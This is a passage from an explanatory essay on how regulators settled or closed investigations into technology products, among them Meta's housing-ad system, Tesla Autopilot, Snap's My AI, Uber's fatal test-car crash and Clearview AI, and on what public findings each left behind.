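If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 60% of the impressions go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the audience. From the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at 10% or less for at least 91.7% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions when measured by sex, and for at least 81% when measured by estimated race. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the full schedule in a letter to the judge.

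An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked the results every four months. For May to August 2024, its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reported 95.1% for sex and 85.5% for race. Guidehouse calculated these figures from totals that Meta had supplied, so their exact match with Meta's own figures is only limited reassurance. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found, among other things, that the results were sensitive to the level of confidence required before the system assigned someone a race from their surname and neighbourhood. Meta had proposed Guidehouse for the job, with the government's consent, and paid its fees.

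Imana and colleagues had no inside access, so they tested the system by buying ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products and services such as golf, hair products and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing so that the new system would apply to it. In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. That result is somewhat circular, because the researchers couldn't see the make-up of the eligible audience and estimated it by averaging the corrected ads.

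Their findings on cost don't depend on that estimate. With the system on, an ad reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12.02% more. In four of the six tests with a hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Guidehouse couldn't have noticed this because it received no cost data and the targets are based on impressions, not people. For example, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced under the settlement.

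The researchers also found a gap in the targets, although they had no evidence that Meta exploited it. The race target lets Meta leave 19% of ads uncorrected. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions, so Meta could meet the target while correcting only a small part of what people see.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of the people who saw it were Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label at all. They tested only one ad, three times, but the results suggest that the binding targets made a difference.

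When the targets were agreed, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. About ten reviews would have fallen due over the full term. The department's public page on the case lists five, the last revised in December 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so the page doesn't show whether Meta met its targets in the final year and a half. Now that the term is over, the agreement no longer obliges Meta to run the system or to keep the information it gave Guidehouse.

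The public has far more data on the replacement than on Special Ad Audience, the tool Meta retired. The reviews began only after that tool was gone, and nobody published comparable figures for it under the settlement. The government has also given up its claims over it, so no court will decide in this case whether the tool discriminated.

### Commitments in Brussels and Rome

The European Commission can close a case under the Digital Services Act (DSA) by making a company's commitments binding and declaring that there are no further grounds for action. It first did this with TikTok Lite, a slimmed-down version of TikTok. Users in France and Spain earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

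On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened an investigation because TikTok had launched the rewards programme without first assessing the risks, especially that children might become addicted. The Commission also threatened to order a suspension. Two days later, TikTok voluntarily suspended the rewards in the EU. TikTok then committed to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal, and the Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August. The case took 105 days, compared with two years for the Commission's first decision against X.

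Unlike TikTok's own suspension, the commitments are enforceable. If TikTok breaks them, the Commission can fine it without having to prove that rewards are addictive. It can also reopen the case if the facts change materially or if TikTok gave it misleading information.

But the Commission published no decision on whether the rewards had broken the law, and no measurement of whether they made people watch for longer. TikTok could probably have measured the effect on viewing time from a few weeks of data from two countries. Another company designing a rewards scheme now knows to write a risk assessment first, but not which kinds of reward do harm. The Commission had to take up addictive design again in its other TikTok case.

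Commitments don't necessarily prevent victims from suing. In *Gasorba v Repsol* (2017), a competition case about Spanish petrol stations, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could still rule on an agreement after the Commission had accepted commitments. The Court added that the national court should treat the Commission's preliminary assessment as an indication that the agreement was unlawful. The assessment is therefore worth reading, although the company never had to answer it in full.

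In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened proceedings against the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn chatbot users clearly that its models can hallucinate, or present invented information as fact. DeepSeek offered commitments to make its warnings clearer and more prominent. The authority accepted them and announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. It can fine the company up to €10 million for breaching the commitments.

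The authority only had to decide whether DeepSeek's warnings about hallucination were good enough, so it didn't need to learn how often the models hallucinate in Italian, on which subjects, or whether a warning changes what users believe. Those findings would have been more useful than the fact that chatbots hallucinate, which was already well known.

### The order against Rytr

An agency can also undo its own settlement. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a tool for generating customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool turned a few words of input into a detailed review containing specifics the user had never supplied, that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, and that the tool had little or no legitimate use. Rytr agreed, without admitting anything, to stop offering services for generating reviews, and the FTC made the order final that December.

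Two of the five commissioners had voted against the case. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House told the agency to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025. It now considered the complaint legally inadequate, on the grounds that supplying a tool isn't illegal just because customers might misuse it. It also found that the order burdened innovation without benefiting the public.

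Critics replied that a tool for writing customer reviews without a customer's experience has little use except deception. They doubted that the order had held back much innovation, because it did not restrict the rest of Rytr's writing assistant. They also pointed out that the facts were the same as a year earlier and only the commissioners had changed.

It's hard to judge between them because the FTC counted the reviews that subscribers generated, not the fake ones that reached a shopping site. The record now holds only a complaint that the FTC has since disowned. If the agency had won at a hearing, it would have had to make findings about how people used the tool. Those findings and the evidence would have stayed on record even if a later commission had lifted the ban.

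### Whether to settle without findings

The Yale law professor Owen Fiss made the classic case against settlement in *Against Settlement* (1984), which compared it to plea bargaining. He argued that a poorer party may settle because it needs the money now or can't tell how strong its case is, and that the people who sign for a large group may not speak for it. A judge who must later interpret or change a decree also has no trial record to work from. Fiss's main objection was that courts exist to explain and enforce public values as well as to resolve disputes, and they lose the chance to explain and enforce those values when the parties settle.

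His point about later supervision applies well to technology companies, whose products change much faster than their decrees. If Meta had asked in 2025 for a looser race target, the judge would have had no findings on how much harm the old algorithm did. Even who supervises a settlement can remain unresolved for years. In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta argued before a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, controls the company's $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

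In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff acted on similar concerns when he refused to approve a settlement between Citigroup and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The SEC had accused Citigroup of selling investors a package of mortgage-linked assets without disclosing that it had helped choose the assets and was betting against them. Citigroup offered to pay $285 million and, as was usual in such settlements, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Rakoff objected that the SEC was asking him to use the court's power without giving him any proven or admitted facts, and that the public had an interest in knowing the truth.

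An appeals court overruled Judge Rakoff in 2014. It held that a judge should check whether a settlement is fair and reasonable and doesn't harm the public interest, but may not insist that the agency prove its allegations. It wrote that trials are primarily about the truth, while consent decrees are "primarily about pragmatism". Rakoff then approved the settlement. The SEC had also taken a Citigroup manager to trial over the same deal, and in 2012 the jury found him not liable. The verdict doesn't clear the bank, but it is a good reason not to treat the allegations in a complaint as proven.

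Agencies argue that settlements bring faster and broader remedies. Companies rarely admit anything, because injured customers could use the admission in their own lawsuits. If agencies insisted on admissions, they would have to try more cases, lose some of them and have fewer staff for the rest. Meta's new ad system was running less than seven months after the government sued. A trial could have taken years, and the judge would probably not have designed a correction system with eight numerical targets and a paid reviewer.

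Broad settlement terms aren't always ambitious, though. In August 2026, Meta agreed to another settlement, over teenagers' use of its platforms, that requires five years of independent audits. EPIC, a US privacy group, called it an improvement but argued that much of it only held Meta to promises it had already made and didn't address the root cause of the harm.

The argument for settling quickly is also much weaker when the company has already withdrawn the product. Every month of delay over Meta's ads could have denied people a chance at a home, whereas Rite Aid's cameras had been off for three years when the FTC filed its complaint. A quick settlement after a withdrawal can still get money to victims, as it did for iTutorGroup's applicants, and it frees staff for other work. But it no longer stops any harm, so the agency gets much less in return for giving up its findings.

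US antitrust law offers a middle course. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, when the Justice Department proposes to settle a civil antitrust suit, it must publish a statement that describes the events behind the alleged violation, explains the remedy and its likely effects, and sets out the alternatives the department considered. The public then has 60 days to comment, the department must respond, and a judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest.

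The company still admits nothing, and other plaintiffs can't use the statement as evidence against it, which removes one of its main reasons to object. But the statement is still the government's version of events, and judges have little power to go beyond it. In 1995 a judge rejected a settlement with Microsoft, partly because he wanted to look into practices the government hadn't challenged, and an appeals court reversed him.

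The FTC has a lighter procedure for its own consent orders, in which it publishes a short analysis and takes comments for 30 days before making an order final. It did this for Rytr, but the procedure doesn't cover settlements that the FTC files in court, such as Rite Aid's. Neither the FTC's procedure nor the Tunney Act requires an agency to identify a root cause, although it's hard for an agency to explain why one remedy is better than another without saying what it thinks went wrong.

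## Probes closed because the company changed course

Many investigations end without even a settlement. The company changes its product, and the regulator closes the case because it decides the remaining problem isn't worth the work. Some regulators then publish a detailed technical analysis, while others give their reason in a sentence.

### How a regulator decides to close

Ofcom's enforcement policy gives its staff several reasons to stop investigating. The Communications Act 2003 requires the regulator to act proportionately and only where action is needed, and Ofcom promises always to seek "the least intrusive regulatory methods" to achieve its objectives. In an earlier draft of the policy, Ofcom committed to "a bias against intervention".

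Ofcom has far more companies to watch than it can investigate. The Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 services, according to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026). By GRC Report's count, Ofcom's investigations over 18 months involved just over 100 of them, or about one in a thousand.

Ofcom weighs harm, strategic significance and cost before opening a case, and the same factors can also justify closing one. After a withdrawal, there is less harm left to prevent, and wrongdoing becomes harder to prove as logs expire and staff leave. But the strategic significance stays the same because other companies may be about to make the same mistake. A regulator can also drop part of a case, as Ofcom did when it narrowed its Grok investigation in 2026.

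Performance targets add to the pressure. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Australia's privacy regulator, aims to finish 80% of the investigations it starts within 12 months, according to iTnews' *Bunnings and Kmart facial recognition probe set to finish by July*. The commissioner at the time admitted this had been a challenge. An old case about a product that no longer exists makes the target harder to meet.

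The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sometimes closes a case because the harm looks small, as it did with an inquiry into Teslas that braked suddenly when nothing was in front of them. NHTSA's *PE22002 Close Resume* cites "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" but adds that closing the case is not a finding that the cars have no defect. A company is therefore wrong to present such a closure as proof that its cars have no defect.

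An investigation closed because harm was low can still document how a product fails. In April 2026 NHTSA ended its investigation of Actually Smart Summon, which lets Tesla owners move a car around a car park with a phone app. The investigation covered nearly 2.6 million cars and found about 100 crashes, mostly with minor damage and none with injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Tesla released six software updates during the investigation. The news site Electrek reported that the closing document described specific failures. In at least two crashes, snow covered the cameras and the system drove on without detecting the blockage. Another car failed to yield to the gate arm of a parking garage.

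### Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which began in 2021, was much larger. Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. After a series of crashes into emergency vehicles, NHTSA investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers watching the road.

It discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars, in the form of a software update that was supposed to make the warnings more effective. Autopilot itself stayed on the road. NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 because of the recall, and explained its reasoning in two documents. The shorter one, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), summarises a review of 956 crashes. The longer one, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*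 (2024), breaks them down as follows:

| What NHTSA concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver turned off the automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
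| Too little data to tell | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its conclusions about Autopilot on the 467 crashes in the first three groups. For 109 of the 211 frontal crashes, it could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before the crash. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. NHTSA also had data on how drivers reacted in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, despite having passed Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention.

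The agency then compared Autopilot with rival systems, which paused their steering assistance when a driver nudged the wheel and resumed it afterwards. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched its steering assistance off, which could discourage drivers from steering at all. Drivers sometimes turned off the steering assistance without realising it while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that encouraged them to trust it, and criticised the name Autopilot for also encouraging that trust.

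This nearly identifies a root cause, and another carmaker could use it to review its own design. But NHTSA did not say who at Tesla chose the design or whether anyone there objected, and it did not decide whether Tesla should have recalled the cars sooner.

NHTSA couldn't calculate how often cars crash with Autopilot on. Tesla receives crash data mainly when an airbag or a similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. The car also needs a phone signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had never received data on through this system. Even a regulator with full access to Tesla's records would therefore have an incomplete count.

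On the day it closed the case, NHTSA opened a follow-up query into whether the recall had worked. By then it knew of 20 relevant crashes in cars with the new software. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) says that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problem, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every job that involved evaluating human behaviour and say whether it still existed, according to the Associated Press (2024). Tesla was then laying off about 10% of its workforce, so NHTSA risked losing access to people who could explain the design.

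By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But drivers can still ignore the road in an updated car, so this figure doesn't settle NHTSA's question. The query opened more than two and a half years ago, and no closing report has surfaced.

Other fixes have also needed re-examining. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a similar query into the driverless taxi company Waymo, whose cars had broken the rules on passing school buses. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished updating its software, according to CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*.

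### Snap's risk assessment

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, closed a case against Snap in 2024 after the company rewrote its risk assessment for My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Snap had added My AI to its messaging app Snapchat for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all British users on 19 April. UK data protection law requires a company to assess the risks of such a project before it starts using people's data.

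The ICO first asked informally for Snap's assessment of My AI. Snap replied that the assessment was a "live document" and that it wasn't inclined to share it. The ICO then used its legal powers to obtain four versions. On 6 October 2023 it provisionally concluded that none was adequate and that Snap had broken the law by launching My AI without an adequate assessment. It proposed to stop Snap from using British users' data for My AI until Snap produced one. Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024.

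The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) sets out the reasons over some 60 pages, and some of them are awkward for Snap. All four early versions of Snap's risk assessment rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high even after safeguards, and recorded that Snap had accepted this risk. A company that reaches this conclusion must consult the ICO before it goes ahead, which Snap had not done. Snap explained that it had meant to write "medium" and that staff had copied the mistake from one version to the next without noticing. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed statement. The ICO accepted the explanation, though it pointed out that Snap had described the same process as "careful, thorough and rigorous". Because the decision includes this evidence, readers can judge the explanation for themselves.

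The decision also shows other developers why they should check that the safeguards described in a risk assessment are still in the product. Snap's early assessments relied on a notice that told new users not to share confidential or sensitive information with My AI. Snap later moved this instruction to a support page without explaining why, although it had evidence that users were sharing such information.

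However, the ICO ruled only that Snap's assessment was adequate as of 22 November 2023. It had provisionally concluded that Snap broke the law during the nearly nine months before that, but it never made a final decision on this. The ICO had been considering an order to fix the assessment, which was no longer needed once the assessment was adequate. But the law requires the assessment before launch, and this requirement is much weaker if a company can satisfy the regulator with one it writes nine months later.

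The ICO also checked whether Snap had considered the risks, not whether its conclusions were right. For example, Snap thought that people would probably be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine, and the ICO made no finding on whether they were. The ICO had obtained Snap's daily log of problems with My AI's answers from April to June 2023, but cited it only once in the decision, as evidence that users had revealed their ethnicity and sexual orientation. Parents can't learn from the decision how often the chatbot gave teenagers bad advice.

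Stephen Almond, who signed the decision, called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" in the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024). Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons said people might easily dismiss such an outcome as "nothing to see here". The real warning was probably the provisional notice, in which the ICO threatened to shut My AI down in Britain. Snap kept My AI available throughout, improved its notice to users, and gave parents a way to switch the chatbot off.

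### X's promise to an Irish court

Ireland's 2024 case against X left a much smaller public record. X had used public posts by its European users to train Grok. In August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the High Court to order X to stop. The DPC claimed that X had refused to stop voluntarily or to delay the next version of Grok. The DPC said this was the first time it had used its emergency power to seek such an order (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

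X agreed within days to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024). On 4 September it gave the court a permanent undertaking (a promise that a court can enforce) to delete these posts and not use them. Its lawyer said X had already deleted them. The DPC agreed to end the case, and the judge, Leonie Reynolds, made no further order. X denied the DPC's claims and said it had always complied with the law, according to The Journal's *Dispute between X and data watchdog over using personal data* (2024).

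The closest thing to a finding is a remark by Reynolds at the August hearing. She said X seemed to have accepted that it needed extra safeguards, but had introduced them months after it started using the posts, and not for everyone at once. But she was explaining why the matter was urgent and had not heard the full evidence.

No court decided whether X had been entitled to use the posts. The undertaking, as reported, covers the posts but not any model that X had trained on them. By contrast, the FTC's settlement with the photo app Everalbum required the company to delete its models as well as the photos. Reynolds believed that X was already using the posts for training. If so, that training may still affect Grok, and the public has no way to check.

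On the day the court case ended, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for an opinion on using personal data to train AI models. The board gave general principles that December but did not rule on X. In April 2025, seven months after the case ended, the DPC opened a new inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The undertaking had covered less than three months of posts, so it could not settle whether X was allowed to use later ones.

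### Three Australian retailers

Three Australian retail chains make an unusually good comparison because they faced the same complaint at the same time. In June 2022 the consumer group CHOICE reported the hardware chain Bunnings, the discount store Kmart and the appliance retailer The Good Guys to the OAIC for using facial recognition on their customers.

Bunnings, Kmart and The Good Guys all stopped using their systems within weeks, and The Good Guys stopped first. When the OAIC (2022) announced formal investigations into Bunnings and Kmart on 12 July, it had already heard that The Good Guys had paused its system, so it made only preliminary inquiries there. Kmart switched off its cameras on 15 July, four days after the investigation into it began. The OAIC continued the Bunnings and Kmart cases until it had published a determination in each, and dropped the case against The Good Guys.

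Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind's determination, *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (2025), took more than three years. It describes a facial recognition system that Kmart used in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022 to catch people who asked for refunds on goods they had never bought. Cameras took five or six pictures of everybody who came in, and again of everybody who went to the returns counter. Software converted the best picture into a numerical description of the face, then compared the faces at the counter with those of people who had recently entered the store and with a list of suspects that the 28 stores shared. Staff could quickly find the footage of a customer arriving, presumably to see whether she had brought the item with her.

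Kind found that Kmart had collected biometric data from everyone who entered, without consent or proper notice. Kmart argued that it could rely on an exception for suspected unlawful activity. Kind accepted that refund fraud was a problem and that the executive responsible for the trial believed the system was necessary. But she found that the system worked against only some kinds of fraud and had prevented little compared with the size of the problem. Kmart had planned to review its effectiveness after a year but said the pandemic had disrupted this. Kind also suggested less intrusive options, such as putting the returns counter at the entrance or requiring proof of purchase. Kmart tightened its refund policy along these lines in August 2024, two years after it switched off the cameras.

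Another retailer could learn a good deal from this, but not whether such a system would save more money than it cost, because the published version redacts how many fraudulent refunds the system stopped, what they were worth, and what Kmart told its staff about the system's weaknesses. Kind did preserve the underlying evidence temporarily by ordering Kmart to keep the remaining data and its internal guidelines for a year after publishing a statement about the case. Kmart must then destroy the personal data.

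The Bunnings case shows why it matters that someone can challenge a finding. Bunnings scanned the faces of hundreds of thousands of customers in about 60 stores between 2018 and 2021, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). In 2024 Kind found that Bunnings did not have customers' consent, that its signs were unclear or missing, and that the scanning was out of proportion to the problem. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* also lists poor staff training and the lack of a clear policy among her findings.

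In February 2026 a tribunal reversed the central part of this decision. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* reports that the tribunal held Bunnings could scan faces without asking customers, because the company could show that violent or threatening people and serious thieves were a recurring problem in its stores. But according to the OAIC, the tribunal agreed that Bunnings had not told customers enough and should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. The ruling removed the main legal obstacle to Bunnings using facial recognition again.

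The OAIC has since rewritten its guidance for retailers to reflect the ruling. If it had closed the Bunnings case when the cameras were turned off, the tribunal would have had nothing to review, and retailers might still not know whether threats to staff can justify scanning every customer. They don't yet know whether refund fraud can justify it. Kmart has also challenged the determination against it, and the tribunal will hold hearings in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

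The OAIC had some reason to close its investigation of The Good Guys. Two similar cases were probably enough to clarify the law, and the company described its system as a trial. But the public never got an official account of how many customers The Good Guys had scanned, what it told them, or how often the system identified the wrong person.

The OAIC dropped the case in 2023 because The Good Guys had suspended its facial recognition system and "indicated that they weren't intending to reinstate it", as iTnews reported. In *W. T. Grant*, the US Supreme Court held that a similar assurance, given under oath, was not enough to make a case moot. The Good Guys had originally promised to suspend the system only until the OAIC finished its investigation, and did not reply when iTnews asked whether the suspension was now permanent.

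## Investigations that were finished after the product was gone

Australia's privacy regulator dropped its case against The Good Guys once the company had switched off its cameras. Other investigators have continued after a withdrawal until they could publish findings. Four of their investigations covered a self-driving test car, a face search engine and two chatbots. In each, readers can compare what the public knew when the company withdrew the product with what was available to read afterwards. The four aren't a random sample, and investigators probably found more than they would in an average case, because one involved a death and all four had made headlines.

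### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The next day, Uber stopped all testing on public roads. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state.

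When Uber stopped testing, the public didn't know why neither the car nor the operator had braked. The city's police chief said the crash would have been hard for either a human or the software to avoid, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. The police then released a dashcam video that seemed to confirm this, since she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. In May 2018, investigators disclosed that the software had detected her about six seconds before the crash, and that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving and relied on the operator to step in. They had not yet explained why the software took so long to recognise the danger.

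The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't fine anyone, answered this in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators the recorded data for the whole trip and played back what the sensors had picked up. The car approached at about 44 mph, and this is how the software handled Herzberg:

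| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
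| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around it, so a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path, so an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow down gently |
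| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg had been walking steadily across the road, but after each new label the software usually assumed she was standing still. If a label lasted long enough, the software expected her to travel along the next lane like a car or a bicycle. It didn't predict that she would be in the Volvo's path until she was almost there.

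Even a correct label might not have been enough, because Uber had not designed the software to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted from the woman's movement that she would cross, but only if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, and it never recognised her as one. Yet Uber's instructors trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives.

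The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, while the operator could take over. But it gave the operator no warning when the delay began. By the end of the second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded the alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

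Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. The software limited deceleration to a maximum of 7 metres per second squared, and its increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching that maximum would have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, and the car had only 1.2. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. The software needed to predict her path several seconds earlier, so discarding the positions was a more serious fault than the delay.

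The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Uber's engineers solved both problems with Volvo after the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume that its sensors worked perfectly.

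### What the operator and the company were doing

The investigators also found that a driver could have seen Herzberg in time. Visibility at the site was considerably better than the dashcam video suggested. In a re-enactment under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet and that her own phone was in her purse. But the tablet's data showed she hadn't touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash, and records from a streaming service showed her account had been playing a television show for the whole drive. According to the cabin camera footage, she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it.

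The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and traced it partly to decisions by Uber's management. Each test car carried two people until autumn 2017, when Uber cut this to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Uber had a camera facing each operator but rarely checked the footage, usually only after someone reported a problem. Through these checks, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's footage, although she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

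Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB concluded that the unit's poor safety culture contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

The courts would probably not have produced an account like this. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A trial would have dealt mainly with her phone, not with how the software discarded an object's earlier positions.

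### Clearview's offer to the Canadian commissioners

Clearview AI, a face search company, left Canada in stages. In March 2020 it suspended all its Canadian users except the national police force, the RCMP. On 6 July the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec, who were jointly investigating the company, announced that Clearview was suspending the RCMP's contract too and would stop offering its service in the country.

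By then journalists had reported that Clearview copied photos from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, and that Canadian police forces and private organisations had used it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's announcement, *Clearview AI ceases offering its facial recognition technology in Canada* (2020), the commissioners were still investigating whether Clearview would delete the data it held on Canadians and stop collecting more. They said they planned to issue findings because the matter was important for Canadians' privacy.

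In October 2020 the commissioners sent Clearview their preliminary conclusions. The company replied that Canadian law didn't apply to it, then proposed a deal. It was "prepared to consider" staying out of Canada for two more years while the commissioners wrote guidelines on AI. In the meantime it would make its best efforts to limit the collection of images it could identify as Canadian. It suggested that in return the commissioners suspend the investigation and publish no report.

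The commissioners refused Clearview's offer. They explained in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc*, published in February 2021, that other organisations planning similar projects should have the benefit of their conclusions. The offer was also worth little to them, because Clearview had promised only to consider staying away. It didn't record which country its images came from, so it could easily have decided that most weren't identifiably Canadian.

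Clearview argued that it needed no consent because the photos were publicly available. The commissioners answered that the exceptions in the federal, Alberta and British Columbia laws cover specific sources, such as directories and newspapers, not everything visible online. They also found that consent would not have made the service lawful, because a reasonable person would not accept a private company's mass surveillance of people who will mostly never be connected to a crime. In Quebec, Clearview had also failed to tell the commissioner that it had created a biometric database.

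The report also showed that people at Canadian police forces and other organisations had opened 48 Clearview accounts and run thousands of searches, although Clearview had said that few Canadians would have used its services. One trial account was used for thousands of searches. For each face, Clearview stored a numerical description with 512 data points. It kept this description even after the photo was removed from the web, so people could not get out of the database by deleting their photos.

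Clearview's accuracy remained unknown because the commissioners didn't test the technology. The company gave them a study in which its software made no mistakes. Clearview said the study followed a method used by the ACLU, but the ACLU called the study misleading. The commissioners noted the dispute and declined to rule on it. Someone the police wrongly suspected because of a Clearview match could learn from the report that the company had no right to use her photo, but not how often such mistakes happened.

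Clearview rejected the findings. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Clearview AI’s Unlawful Practices Represented Mass Surveillance of Canadians, Commissioners Say* (2021), the company showed no willingness to follow the recommendations to stop collecting Canadians' images and delete those it had. The federal commissioner could not order it to comply, but the three provincial authorities could, and they did so in December 2021. Clearview went to court, and in December 2024 the Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order.

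In May 2025, an Alberta judge accepted that the province's privacy law applied to Clearview, but ruled that the law's exception for publicly available information was so narrow that it violated freedom of expression. Read literally, the law could also have required an ordinary search engine to get consent. The commissioners' interpretation had therefore exposed a fault in the law, much as the Bunnings determination led a tribunal to reconsider when a shop may scan faces. Neither judge would have had an order to review if the commissioners had accepted Clearview's offer.

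### Iruda's nine billion sentences

In December 2020, the South Korean startup Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. Users soon complained about racist, homophobic and ableist answers, and Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) opened an investigation on 12 January.

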